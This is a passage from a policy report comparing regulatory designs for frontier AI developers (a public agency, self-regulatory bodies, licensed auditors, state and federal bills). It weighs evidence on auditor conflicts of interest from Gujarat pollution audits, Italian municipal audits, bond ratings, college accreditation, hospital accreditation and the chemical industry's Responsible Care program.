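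### The case for a public agency

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a federal agency for AI that would be modelled on aviation regulation and could block a release. Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, in September 2026, former Treasury official Graham Steele argued that SROs may have only a narrow role. Both positions are compatible with some industry involvement but leave the most important decisions to public officials.

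A public agency does not compete for clients, so developers cannot shop for a more lenient regulator. It also has a duty to people who never buy the developers' products, such as the victims of a biological attack.

The power to block a release is also useful in a winner-take-all contest, where the threat of a later fine may deter nobody. And an agency can impose the same delay on every developer, which avoids much of the antitrust problem that would arise if competitors agreed on one themselves.

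The FRONTIER Act contains a more limited version of this power. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and anyone who violated an emergency order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million or up to ten years in prison.

When the evidence about a model's safety is unclear, an emergency power leaves the model on the market, because officials must show that it is dangerous. A rule requiring advance approval keeps the model off the market until the developer shows that it is safe enough. Evidence about frontier models will often be unclear because, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, there is no settled science for assessing them. Who bears the burden of proof could therefore matter more than the exact tests.

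The main practical objection is that governments do not have enough experts. Expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly gathered in private companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations piece. Public oversight can also be expensive, even when it involves no testing. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of its auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

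Even the aviation model contains a good deal of enforced self-regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work on aircraft, partly because it lacks the staff to do it all itself. Investigators criticized its oversight of that arrangement after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. An AI agency with too few experts might similarly approve every release formally while depending on the developer's employees for the tests.

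The other serious objection is that the agency would be open to political pressure. An administration eager for growth could have it approve everything, while one hostile to a particular company could have it delay that company's models. Developers had already seen from the export controls of June 2026 how sudden and improvised federal intervention could be. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders, published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, but a determined president and Congress could weaken all of them.

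Licensed auditors are not free of political control either. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses IVOs. An administration that wanted lenient oversight could license lenient IVOs. This might be harder for the public to notice than an agency approving a dangerous model under its own name.

### A middle position

In their plan for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy divide the work according to how much harm industry influence could do. Nguyen was previously the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi advised the government's main standards institute on AI.

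The proposal would bar industry funding for the standards that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would instead pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that builds benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. One suggested pairing is RAND, a research organization with experience of classified work, with civil rights specialists such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

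This arrangement uses industry expertise without letting companies decide what counts as a pass. The paper questions whether independent board members are enough, because their interests can change over time and move the board away from public priorities. Separating the funding would be harder to undo without anyone noticing.

Under the plan, each company would commit money for several years and grant access to its models, including unreleased ones, in the same agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either after a critical report. The plan would divide results into public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details of dangerous capabilities. It would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, since foreign regulators may distrust an American body funded by industry.

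But the design of a testing tool can affect the results. Suppose a shared tool stops every test after one hour, and a model needs three hours to break into a computer network. Every evaluator using the tool will report that the model failed, even if the evaluator is fully independent. The people writing the standards would therefore need the power to reject or change the tools.

The plan is also vague about who would pay for evaluations in the long term. Public-interest institutions can become dependent on a funder too, and existing nonprofits may not have enough staff to test every frontier model. The authors admit that no institution has yet done frontier evaluation at scale. They would begin by certifying developers' processes and continuous monitoring, and say plainly that early results were provisional.

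### How the AI designs compare

The table divides the work as each proposal or law does. For designs without a complete plan, some entries remain open.

| Design | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO | The FARO, subject to a federal veto | At first, auditors whom developers hire | The FARO, under a federal agency | Industry |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, working with federal agencies | The body | Nobody at first; later, models that fail could not launch in the US | Mostly industry |
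| Thomas's supervised SRO | The SRO, or its supervisor if the SRO's response is inadequate | The SRO | The SRO, with a federal supervisor behind it | Suppliers of computing power, through a levy |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported | The Authority | Auditors it certifies | Not settled | Probably its members |
| Regulatory markets | The government sets outcomes; private regulators write the detailed rules | Licensed private regulators | The government can revoke a regulator's licence | Developers |
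| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state sets criteria for auditors, who propose their own methods | Auditors whom developers hire | The state can remove auditors | Developers |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The legislature sets the topics; each developer writes its framework | An auditor whom the developer hires | The state attorney general | Developers |
| U.S. House of Representatives FRONTIER Act, for very large developers | The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements; each developer writes its framework | A licensed IVO whom the developer hires | The Commerce Department, the US attorney general and some state attorneys general | Developers |
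| Brundage and colleagues | Governments, industry and the developers themselves | Accredited private auditors | An "auditor of auditors" can discipline auditors | Undecided |
| Public agency on the aviation model | The agency | The agency | The agency, by blocking a release | Taxpayers or an industry levy |
| Council on Foreign Relations authors | A body that takes no industry money | Public-interest institutions | Not settled | Industry for shared tools; others for standards |

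Supporters of these designs disagree partly about values, such as how much delay is worth accepting for a safer model. But much of the disagreement depends on questions that evidence from other industries can help answer:

- Do auditors report fewer breaches when the audited firm chooses and pays them? Illinois relies on conflict rules to prevent this, while still leaving the choice and the payment to the developer.
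- Will an industry-funded body punish a member that supplies much of its income? The planned Standards Authority would need to do so with only a few large members.
- Can a government agency tell when a private overseer has become too lenient, and will it act? The case for supervised SROs depends on this, as does the case for licensing IVOs.
- When certifiers compete for clients, do they compete mainly on quality or on leniency? Regulatory markets need the first.
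- Can anyone measure the safety of frontier AI well enough to revoke a licence before a disaster?
- Can a public agency hire enough experts to make its own decisions, and keep making them consistently when the government changes?

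## Does it matter who pays the auditor?

The best evidence on whether auditors go easy on clients who choose and pay them comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In a two-year trial reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed the way about half the factories got their auditors. Independent engineers then repeated some of the auditors' measurements, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and drains.

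### How Gujarat's audits worked

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. In the part of the system that the trial covered, each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and sent their report to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

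On paper, the system had several safeguards. The board recertified audit teams every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

Judging by the prices they charged, many auditors appear to have skipped the measurements. Plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, although the researchers estimated that a proper one at a textile plant cost about $800. In interviews, auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200. The board trusted the reports so little that its reviews were mostly a formality. Industry representatives asked the court to abolish the audits because the board did not follow them up.

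### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. In 2009 and 2010, 240 of them carried on as before. For the other 233, the researchers and the board made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool and nothing from the plant.
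- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not where.
- In the second year, an auditor's fee depended on how closely its readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

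Near the end of the second year, engineers also repeated readings at a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors. They did not warn those auditors or pass the results to the board.

### What the auditors reported

At the plants that hired their own auditors, the auditors reported readings that clustered just below the legal limit. For particles in chimney smoke, they reported that 93 percent of plants complied, and they placed 73 percent of readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found 19 percent of readings in that range and 59 percent above the limit. If plants had been controlling their pollution just enough to pass, the engineers' readings would also have clustered just below the limit.

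Across all the pollutants, 84.5 percent of the auditors' readings at these plants were within the limit, compared with 55.7 percent of the engineers'. About 29 in every 100 of the auditors' readings therefore falsely showed compliance. At the plants with assigned auditors, about 5 in 100 did, roughly 80 percent fewer.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant the researchers had assigned to them than at one that had hired them. Most of the difference between the groups therefore cannot be due to more honest firms replacing less honest ones. About three in ten plants in each group submitted no audit, but adjusting for this did not change the main findings much.

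Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

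The cuts in pollution came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report, so few additional plants came within the legal limit. When the board's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the board threatened the plant with closure or cut off its utilities more than 70 percent of the time. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution where a public authority was already willing to impose severe penalties.

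Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the results might weaken over time if the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

### Four changes at once

The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from ending plants' payments to their auditors. It was too small to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Plants that still chose their auditors could keep picking lenient ones, even if a central pool paid the fees. Auditors assigned by the board might still invent readings if their pay didn't cover the tests. Higher pay without checks would let auditors keep the extra money without doing the tests.

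The researchers also raised the pool's money themselves, so the plants with assigned auditors paid nothing. The trial therefore did not test an industry levy, although a levy should give auditors much the same incentives.

At the plants with assigned auditors, reported pollution fell during the first year. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Actual pollution is unlikely to have risen so suddenly, so auditors were probably reporting more of what they found. This also suggests that some of them had still been underreporting pollution in the first year, despite random assignment, a flat fee and repeat checks.

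But all the assigned auditors moved to the new pay scheme together, so the second-year result was not a randomized comparison. The researchers also used the first year's readings to show each auditor how they would score its accuracy, so some of the jump may have come from auditors realizing how closely they were being checked.

Rechecking auditors' work may improve it even when plants still choose and pay their auditors. Among such plants, reports became more accurate if engineers had recently rechecked one of the audit firm's clients. Duflo and colleagues treat this evidence as tentative, but it suggests that client-paid auditors become more careful when they think someone may repeat their work.

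### Changing who chooses but not who pays

Italy was introducing a reform that fundamentally changed the incentives of the accountants who audit town budgets at a time when Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had done so for third-party auditors. Vannutelli (2022) studied the results in about 5,600 municipalities in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*.

Under the old system, the mayor effectively chose the auditor for a three-year term, renewable once. A 2011 law replaced this choice with a random draw from a list of qualified accountants. National rules kept fees within narrow limits before and after the reform, so the main change was who chose the auditor. Towns switched between 2012 and 2015 as their auditors' terms ended, which let Vannutelli compare towns that had switched with towns that had not yet switched.

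After the switch, towns' net budget surpluses rose by 8 percent and their debt repayments by 9 percent. Revenue from the local property tax rose by more than 20 percent, apparently because towns got better at taxing property they had previously missed. The gains were larger where auditors had probably been closest to the mayor before the switch.

These figures measure the towns' finances, not the honesty of the auditors' reports. Italian municipal auditors also advise on the budget, so some of the improvement may come from better advice. The national government wanted larger surpluses, but residents may have wanted them less. Even so, the figures are good evidence that the power to choose an auditor matters when the rules on pay stay the same.

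The draw also ended auditors' hope of reappointment. Before the reform, 57 percent got a second term; afterwards, about 1 percent did. The improvement was larger in towns where the last auditor chosen under the old system was in a first term and could still have been reappointed. Social ties seem to have mattered as well. Nearly a third of auditors had lived in the town they audited, and the gains came mainly from towns where the new auditor lived at least an hour away.

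Random assignment can also send an auditor who is independent but knows too little. Italy required auditors of larger towns to have more experience, and Vannutelli found that the effects were larger when auditors had more expertise.

### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

A change in who paid American credit rating agencies comes closer to testing whether the payer matters. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) continued charging investors until July 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used Moody's rating of each bond as a benchmark for S&P's.

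"Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings? Historical Evidence" compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. If American companies had simply become safer, Moody's ratings should have risen as well and the gap should have remained.

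S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues calculate that this lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain that pattern.

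However, a higher rating is not necessarily less accurate. *The Credit Ratings Game* predicts inflated ratings when issuers pay, but issuers who pay may also share information that investors lack. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same period and reports that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults once issuers paid them. The agencies' more optimistic ratings were also associated with higher later profits for the issuers.

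Both explanations could be true. S&P might have learned more about issuers in general and still given its best customers the benefit of the doubt. The 1974 switch is stronger evidence that charging issuers changed the ratings than that it made them worse, because nobody could remeasure a bond's risk the way the engineers remeasured pollution.

Investors can want inflated ratings too. In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations often require financial firms to hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings. A generous rating lets these firms earn the higher yield without holding the extra capital.

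### Fees and warnings in financial audits

Studies of company accounts give more support to the view that client payment is harmless. Many examine going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns of substantial doubt that a company can stay in business over the next year. Companies dislike these warnings because they can frighten lenders and investors.

An auditor that also sells a client other services, such as tax advice, has more income to lose if it upsets that client. But DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between an auditor's willingness to issue a going-concern opinion and its non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees.

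*Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* also reports no link between non-audit fees and auditors' warnings among manufacturers in financial difficulty. Companies that paid higher audit fees were more likely to receive a warning. That could mean that well-paid auditors do better work, or only that auditors charge more when a company is in trouble and needs closer examination.

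DeFond and colleagues' explanation is that auditors fear lawsuits and damage to their reputations more than they value the extra fees. This is plausible for going-concern opinions because a mistake can become obvious within months. If a company collapses soon after a clean report, its shareholders have a reason to sue and large losses to claim. Discovery, in the auditor's calculation described earlier, is therefore likely and expensive. In Gujarat, by contrast, hardly anyone checked the auditors' readings before the trial, and the people who lived near the plants were not the auditors' customers.

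Some studies link non-audit fees to weaker independence, while others find no link. Among smaller American audit firms, heavier dependence on a client's fees was associated with more questionable accounting before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but not afterwards. The act, passed after the Enron scandal, tightened the oversight of auditors. The association may have disappeared because legal risk offset the pressure to please clients, though other things also changed after Enron.

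A more basic limitation of the fee studies is that every company in them chose and paid its own auditor, and only the size of the fees varied. This is a little like studying the effects of smoking by comparing people who smoke ten cigarettes a day with people who smoke twenty. An auditor with no consulting income still wants to be hired for next year's audit. So the lack of a link with non-audit fees is weak evidence of what would happen if someone else chose the auditor.

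### The rating assignment system that stalled

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress considered stopping issuers from choosing who rated their structured finance products, which are securities built from pools of loans such as mortgages. Senator Al Franken was the idea's main supporter. As DBRS, a rating agency that opposed the plan, described it to the SEC, a new self-regulatory organization called the Credit Rating Agency Board would have chosen an agency from an approved group to give each product its first rating.

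Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, was weaker. It required the SEC to study the idea and then create an assignment system, but only as the SEC found "necessary or appropriate in the public interest". According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012), the SEC's staff wanted more research before the agency decided.

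The SEC staff's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) compared assignment with two milder options, according to the law firm Orrick. One would have modified an existing SEC program, and the other would have changed how agencies were paid. The report recommended a roundtable, which the SEC held in May 2013. The SEC had still not adopted an assignment system when SFA (2021), an industry group for structured finance, argued against the "previously proposed" models. The section was still in the U.S. Code in May 2026.

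SFA argues that having a board assign rating agencies would replace one conflict of interest with another. The board could favour particular agencies, and agencies could lobby it for work. But the board would not earn more when a rating was higher, so the conflict would be less direct than the present one. SFA also objects that a small board would replace the judgement of many different investors. This objection is less persuasive because the issuer usually chooses the agency now.

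A better objection is that the quality of ratings might fall. An agency that is assigned its work has less reason to improve its methods unless the board rewards accuracy, and accuracy is hard to measure quickly. Suppose an agency says that each of 100 products has a 2 percent chance of defaulting, when the true chance is 4 percent. If the defaults are independent, there is about a 23 percent chance that no more than two default and the agency looks right. In a recession many would default together, which would make accuracy even harder to judge fairly.

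Defenders of the present system also point to its record. PPI, a think tank, notes that products with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets at the centre of the 2008 crisis. This shows that agencies could rank products by risk, but all the ratings could still have been too high. For example, if the best-rated products defaulted 10 percent of the time and the worst-rated 60 percent, the ranking would be correct even though the best-rated products were not safe.

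Winning political support for the plan may have been harder than designing it. Issuers would lose the power to choose their agency, and established agencies might lose business, so both had reason to lobby against it. The investors who might benefit were more scattered. Italy's reform also met resistance, and in 2019 large municipalities won back the right to appoint the head of their audit boards.

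Smaller changes have been easier to make. In 2008 New York's attorney general and rating agencies agreed that issuers would pay upfront, as Bolton and colleagues propose, but issuers could still choose a different agency next time.

### Payment, selection and checking

The evidence is easier to interpret when we separate what changed in each case.

| Case | Who chose | Who paid | Outside checks | Result |
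|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, assigned auditors | Plants, then random assignment | Plants, then a central pool | Repeat readings added | About 80 percent fewer false reports of compliance |
| Gujarat, auditors hired by plants, after a recheck | No change | No change | Repeat readings added | More accurate reports, on tentative evidence |
| Italian towns | Mayors, then a random draw | No change | No change | Stronger town finances |
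| S&P in 1974 | Issuers gained bargaining power | Investors, then issuers | No change | Higher ratings, with their accuracy in dispute |
| Going-concern studies | No change | Only the amount varied | No change | No link with non-audit fees |

The case for changing who selects the auditor is fairly strong. Italy's reform improved results without changing the pay rules, and Gujarat's much larger package of reforms included random assignment of auditors. Italy's results also suggest that the chance of reappointment is a large part of the problem, so a single fixed term might bring some of the benefit even if the client chose the auditor.

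Checking auditors' reports probably has its own effect, but the direct evidence comes from a small part of one trial. A few checks can deter many false reports. If each plant has a 20 percent chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who lies about ten plants has about an 89 percent chance that engineers will visit at least one of them. This only works if the second measurement is reliable and comes soon enough to compare with the first.

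There is less evidence on the effect of payment alone. S&P's switch to charging issuers shows that who pays can influence ratings, but issuers gained bargaining power at the same time. Payment should matter less once the client can no longer choose or dismiss its auditor.

Conflict rules alone do not seem to be enough. Gujarat limited how long an auditor could keep a client and threatened to decertify dishonest auditors, yet auditors falsely reported compliance in more than a quarter of the readings. The conflict rules in Illinois's AI law will need much better enforcement than Gujarat's had.

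## Do accreditors discipline the members who fund them?

A single client has less power over an accreditor than a Gujarat factory had over its auditor. An accreditor may collect fees from thousands of colleges or hospitals, so it can usually afford to lose one. But people from those institutions often help run the accreditor, and its harshest penalty can put an institution out of business. Both facts can discourage an accreditor from disciplining its members, and their effects are easy to confuse with the effect of depending on members' fees.

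### Why a college needs its accreditor

American students can use federal grants and loans only at accredited colleges. The government provided more than $136 billion of this aid in the 2013 fiscal year. Under the Higher Education Act, private accreditors judge the quality of a college's education, and the US Department of Education decides which accreditors to recognize. The Department must check that an accreditor's standards are effective, but the act forbids it to dictate their content.

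A college that loses its accreditation also loses access to federal aid. For-profit colleges may get up to 90 percent of their revenue from this aid, so few of them could survive without it.

Other colleges do much of the judging. The college first evaluates itself against the accreditor's standards. Volunteers, mostly from other member colleges, then visit and write a confidential report. A board that includes representatives of member colleges and the public makes the final decision, which can stand for up to ten years.

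*Higher Education* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines how often accreditors punished colleges. GAO investigates federal programs for Congress. Between October 2009 and March 2014, accreditors sanctioned 621 schools, or about 8 percent of their members. They put 328 on probation and withdrew accreditation from 66. That is about 15 withdrawals a year among nearly 7,000 schools.

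These numbers would be reassuring if nearly all the schools were good, so GAO compared the sanctions schools received with their student outcomes, including graduation rates, dropout rates and loan defaults. On average, accreditors were no more likely to put a school on probation or end its accreditation if its outcomes were weak than if they were strong. They were more likely to sanction schools with weak finances.

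The average does not show the difference between regional and national accreditors. Regional accreditors each covered one part of the country, while national accreditors worked nationwide and mostly served career colleges.

| | Regional accreditors | National accreditors |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 96 percent public or nonprofit | 83 percent for-profit |
| More likely to punish schools with weak student outcomes? | Yes | No |
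| More likely to punish schools with weak finances? | Yes | Yes |

Both kinds of accreditor depended on their members for money, so member funding alone cannot explain why only the regional accreditors' sanctions were associated with student outcomes. Differences in who enrolled don't seem to explain the results either, since GAO's findings on individual outcomes did not change when it controlled for student characteristics such as the shares who were low-income, older or part-time.

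Accreditors told GAO that academic quality was hard to measure. Official graduation rates, for example, left out part-time and returning students, who make up much of community college enrolment. Finances were easier to judge because colleges submitted audited accounts, and one national accreditor employed a full-time analyst to study them. An accreditor also loses less by punishing a college close to bankruptcy, since that college may not be able to pay future fees.

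Accreditors also argued that sanctions were a poor measure of their influence, because they could refuse to admit a weak school or help a member improve without sanctioning it. This might explain why colleges with poor results were not sanctioned. However, students would keep enrolling and borrowing while the accreditor worked with the college privately. The Center for American Progress (2019), a progressive think tank, compares accreditation to a safety seal that tells students an expert has vetted the college. A college that barely passed gets the same seal as an excellent one.

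### The accreditor that lost its own recognition

The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) was a national accreditor whose members were mostly for-profit colleges. They included ITT Technical Institute and many campuses of Corinthian Colleges, two chains that federal and state authorities accused of misleading students. Corinthian went bankrupt in 2015 and ITT in 2016, and both were still accredited when they failed. ACICS had ordered ITT to show why it should keep its accreditation but not withdrawn it.

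Most of the cost fell on students and taxpayers. In 2022 the government cancelled $5.8 billion in loans for former Corinthian students and $3.9 billion for former ITT students.

The Department of Education withdrew its recognition of ACICS in September 2016, and Education Secretary John King rejected an appeal that December. ACICS sued. In March 2018 a federal judge ruled that King had failed to consider relevant evidence and sent the case back to the Department. The new secretary, Betsy DeVos, restored recognition temporarily in April and formally in November.

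In 2020 *USA Today* reported that ACICS had accredited Reagan National University in South Dakota, where the paper's reporters found no sign of students or teachers. The Department withdrew recognition again in 2021 and rejected ACICS's final appeal in August 2022, nearly six years after the first withdrawal.

The size of its members may have made ACICS more cautious about disciplining them. ITT had more than 130 campuses. Suppose an accreditor charges the same fee for each of 900 campuses. Expelling one campus would reduce its income by about 0.1 percent, while expelling a chain of 130 would reduce it by 14 percent. A large chain can therefore have leverage over its accreditor that a single college does not.

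ACICS fits the sceptics' predictions, but it became famous because its failures were so bad. Other accreditors' sanction rates varied widely during the period GAO studied. Two each sanctioned fewer than 2 percent of their members, and another sanctioned 41 percent.

### Hospitals that the Joint Commission passed

Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans and some younger people with disabilities, pays only hospitals that meet its health and safety requirements. A hospital can show that it meets them by passing a state inspection or by getting accredited by an approved private body. Most choose the Joint Commission, which in 2002 accredited 82 percent of the hospitals in Medicare. The program paid them about $98 billion for inpatient care that year.

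Hospitals pay the Joint Commission for accreditation, and associations of hospitals and doctors have long chosen much of its board. But its inspectors are employees, unlike the volunteers who inspect colleges for accreditors.

State officials reinspect a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days of the Commission's visit. These checks resemble the repeat readings in Gujarat but are less precise, because a hospital can change between visits. GAO's *Medicare* (2004) examines 500 hospitals that both sets of inspectors visited between 2000 and 2002. State inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 of them, and the Commission had found no comparable problems at 123 of those 157, or 78 percent.

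At one Texas hospital, the Commission missed that staff were not preparing and administering drugs as the law required or properly supervising outside nurses. At an Alabama hospital, it missed that fire alarms and extinguishers went without annual inspections.

The Commission's president, Dennis O'Leary, told American Medical News (2004) that the most important fact was that hospitals had met 98 percent of Medicare's requirements. But each inspection covered 22 broad requirements, so a hospital that failed one would still meet more than 95 percent. The hospitals could therefore average 98 percent even if almost a third of them had a serious deficiency, as GAO found.

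State inspectors make mistakes too. Those in California, Illinois and Ohio found serious deficiencies in more than 45 percent of their inspections, while those in Louisiana found none. Such a large gap probably reflects differences among the inspectors as well as among the hospitals.

Problems that the states overlooked do not necessarily make the Commission look worse, however. Suppose 100 hospitals have serious problems and state inspectors identify 50 of them. If the Commission identifies 22 percent of the 100, independently of the states, it should also identify about 22 percent of the 50. False alarms by state inspectors would make the Commission look worse, and the Commission did complain that the states interpreted some requirements differently.

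Its complaint about corrected problems is more persuasive. Suppose the Commission finds problems at 60 of the 100 hospitals that have them, and 50 of those 60 fix the problems before the state inspectors arrive. Even inspectors who miss nothing will then find problems at only 50 hospitals, including the 40 that the Commission missed. The Commission will appear to have missed 80 percent of the hospitals with problems, when it missed 40 percent. The 78 percent figure may therefore exaggerate how often the Commission missed problems.

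But corrections cannot explain why the Commission missed serious deficiencies at 123 hospitals, about a quarter of the sample. Federal reviewers had considered whether the problems were likely to have existed when the Commission visited, and had given it a chance to dispute their findings.

The gap may have more to do with inspection methods than with fees. The Commission missed 81 percent of the serious problems with buildings and fire safety, compared with 60 percent of those with patient care. State agencies generally inspected fire safety separately, while the Commission relied partly on hospitals' self-assessments. It also announced its visits in advance and did not plan to stop until 2006. Dependence on hospital fees could have encouraged these more lenient methods, but GAO did not test this.

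Medicare officials had little power to insist on better methods because Congress had written the Commission's authority into law. They could put other accreditors on probation, but not the Commission's hospital program. Congress ended this special status in 2008.

The officials also used a misleading measure of performance. They divided the number of deficient hospitals an accreditor had missed by the number of all hospitals in the sample, including good ones. An accreditor that missed all 14 bad hospitals in a sample of 79 would score 18 percent, below the 20 percent that triggered a review.

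In February 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare proposed limiting the consulting services that accreditors can sell to the facilities they accredit. The limits would remove one conflict of interest, but hospitals would still choose and pay their accreditors.

### What happens to patients

The Joint Commission can reasonably reply that its purpose is to improve hospitals, not to catch as many violations as possible. In 2003 it surveyed 1,524 hospitals under its old process and required improvements at 1,191, but did not move to deny accreditation to any. If this approach works, accredited hospitals should give better care even though the Commission almost never denies accreditation.

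*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. It used data on more than four million Medicare admissions and adjusted for patients' recorded illnesses and the hospitals' size, location and teaching status.

For 15 common medical conditions, 10.2 percent of patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6 percent at state-inspected hospitals. Lam and colleagues did not count this difference as statistically significant because they used a strict threshold to account for testing several outcomes. The death rate after six kinds of surgery was 2.4 percent in both groups. Fewer medical patients at accredited hospitals were readmitted within 30 days, 22.4 percent compared with 23.2 percent. But patients rated state-inspected hospitals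 slightly higher, at 3.4 stars out of five compared with 3.2.

The surgeon Carlos Pellegrini defended accreditation in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons, 2019). He pointed out that 93 percent of the state-inspected hospitals in the study had fewer than 100 beds. Large hospitals treat the sickest patients, and billing records do not show how sick each patient was.

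Pellegrini also argued that a small difference could save many lives. Among more than three million medical patients, the lower death rate would mean about 12,000 fewer deaths, with a range of roughly 3,000 to 24,000 given the uncertainty in Lam and colleagues' estimate. Accreditation would have saved these lives only if it caused the difference, and Lam and colleagues thought that hospitals with more money might be more likely to seek accreditation.

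The study gives little support to claims that accreditation makes hospitals much better, but it also counts against the sceptics' view. If inspectors paid by hospitals tolerated much more dangerous care than state inspectors did, patients at accredited hospitals should have been more likely to die, and there was no sign that they were. Both kinds of inspection could still be weak, since the study had no uninspected hospitals for comparison.

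*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patient mortality at 1,984 hospitals during Joint Commission visits with mortality at the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. This avoids comparing different kinds of hospital. According to Lam and colleagues' summary, patients admitted during the week of the visit were less likely to die, but mortality then returned to its usual level. Staff apparently gave safer care while inspectors were watching. This suggests that visits can do some good, but also that inspectors see better care than hospitals usually give.

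Other research is more favourable to accreditors. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* reviews 24 studies of clinical outcomes, of which 15 found benefits and five found none. Several found fewer deaths at hospitals that complied well with accreditation standards than at those that complied poorly. In those cases, the inspectors' findings were informative about safety, unlike many of the reports in Gujarat. But good managers might help a hospital both to pass inspections and to keep patients alive, so compliance may not have caused the better results.

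*Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) compared accredited and unaccredited hospitals on 16 measures of care quality. According to Lam and colleagues, the accredited hospitals scored marginally better. Most of the study's authors worked for the Joint Commission, which is a reason to give more weight to independent research.

### A chemical association that expelled nobody

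The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US industry group, created Responsible Care in 1989 to improve its members' safety and environmental performance. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply during the 1980s, partly because of a gas leak in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. The association required all of its members, about 180 companies, to join the program.

Responsible Care was closer to voluntary self-regulation than to accreditation. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

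The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check their reports.

King and Lenox studied federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of a similar size in the same part of the industry. Companies in Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than their peers, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. But King and Lenox found no evidence that dirtier companies were rushing to join or that cleaner ones were leaving.

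Members then improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members, even though dirty companies often have easier ways to cut pollution than clean ones. King and Lenox suggest that membership could work as a kind of insurance. After an accident or a lawsuit, a company could point to Responsible Care as proof that it had followed accepted practice, so it would have less reason to spend money on cleaner production.

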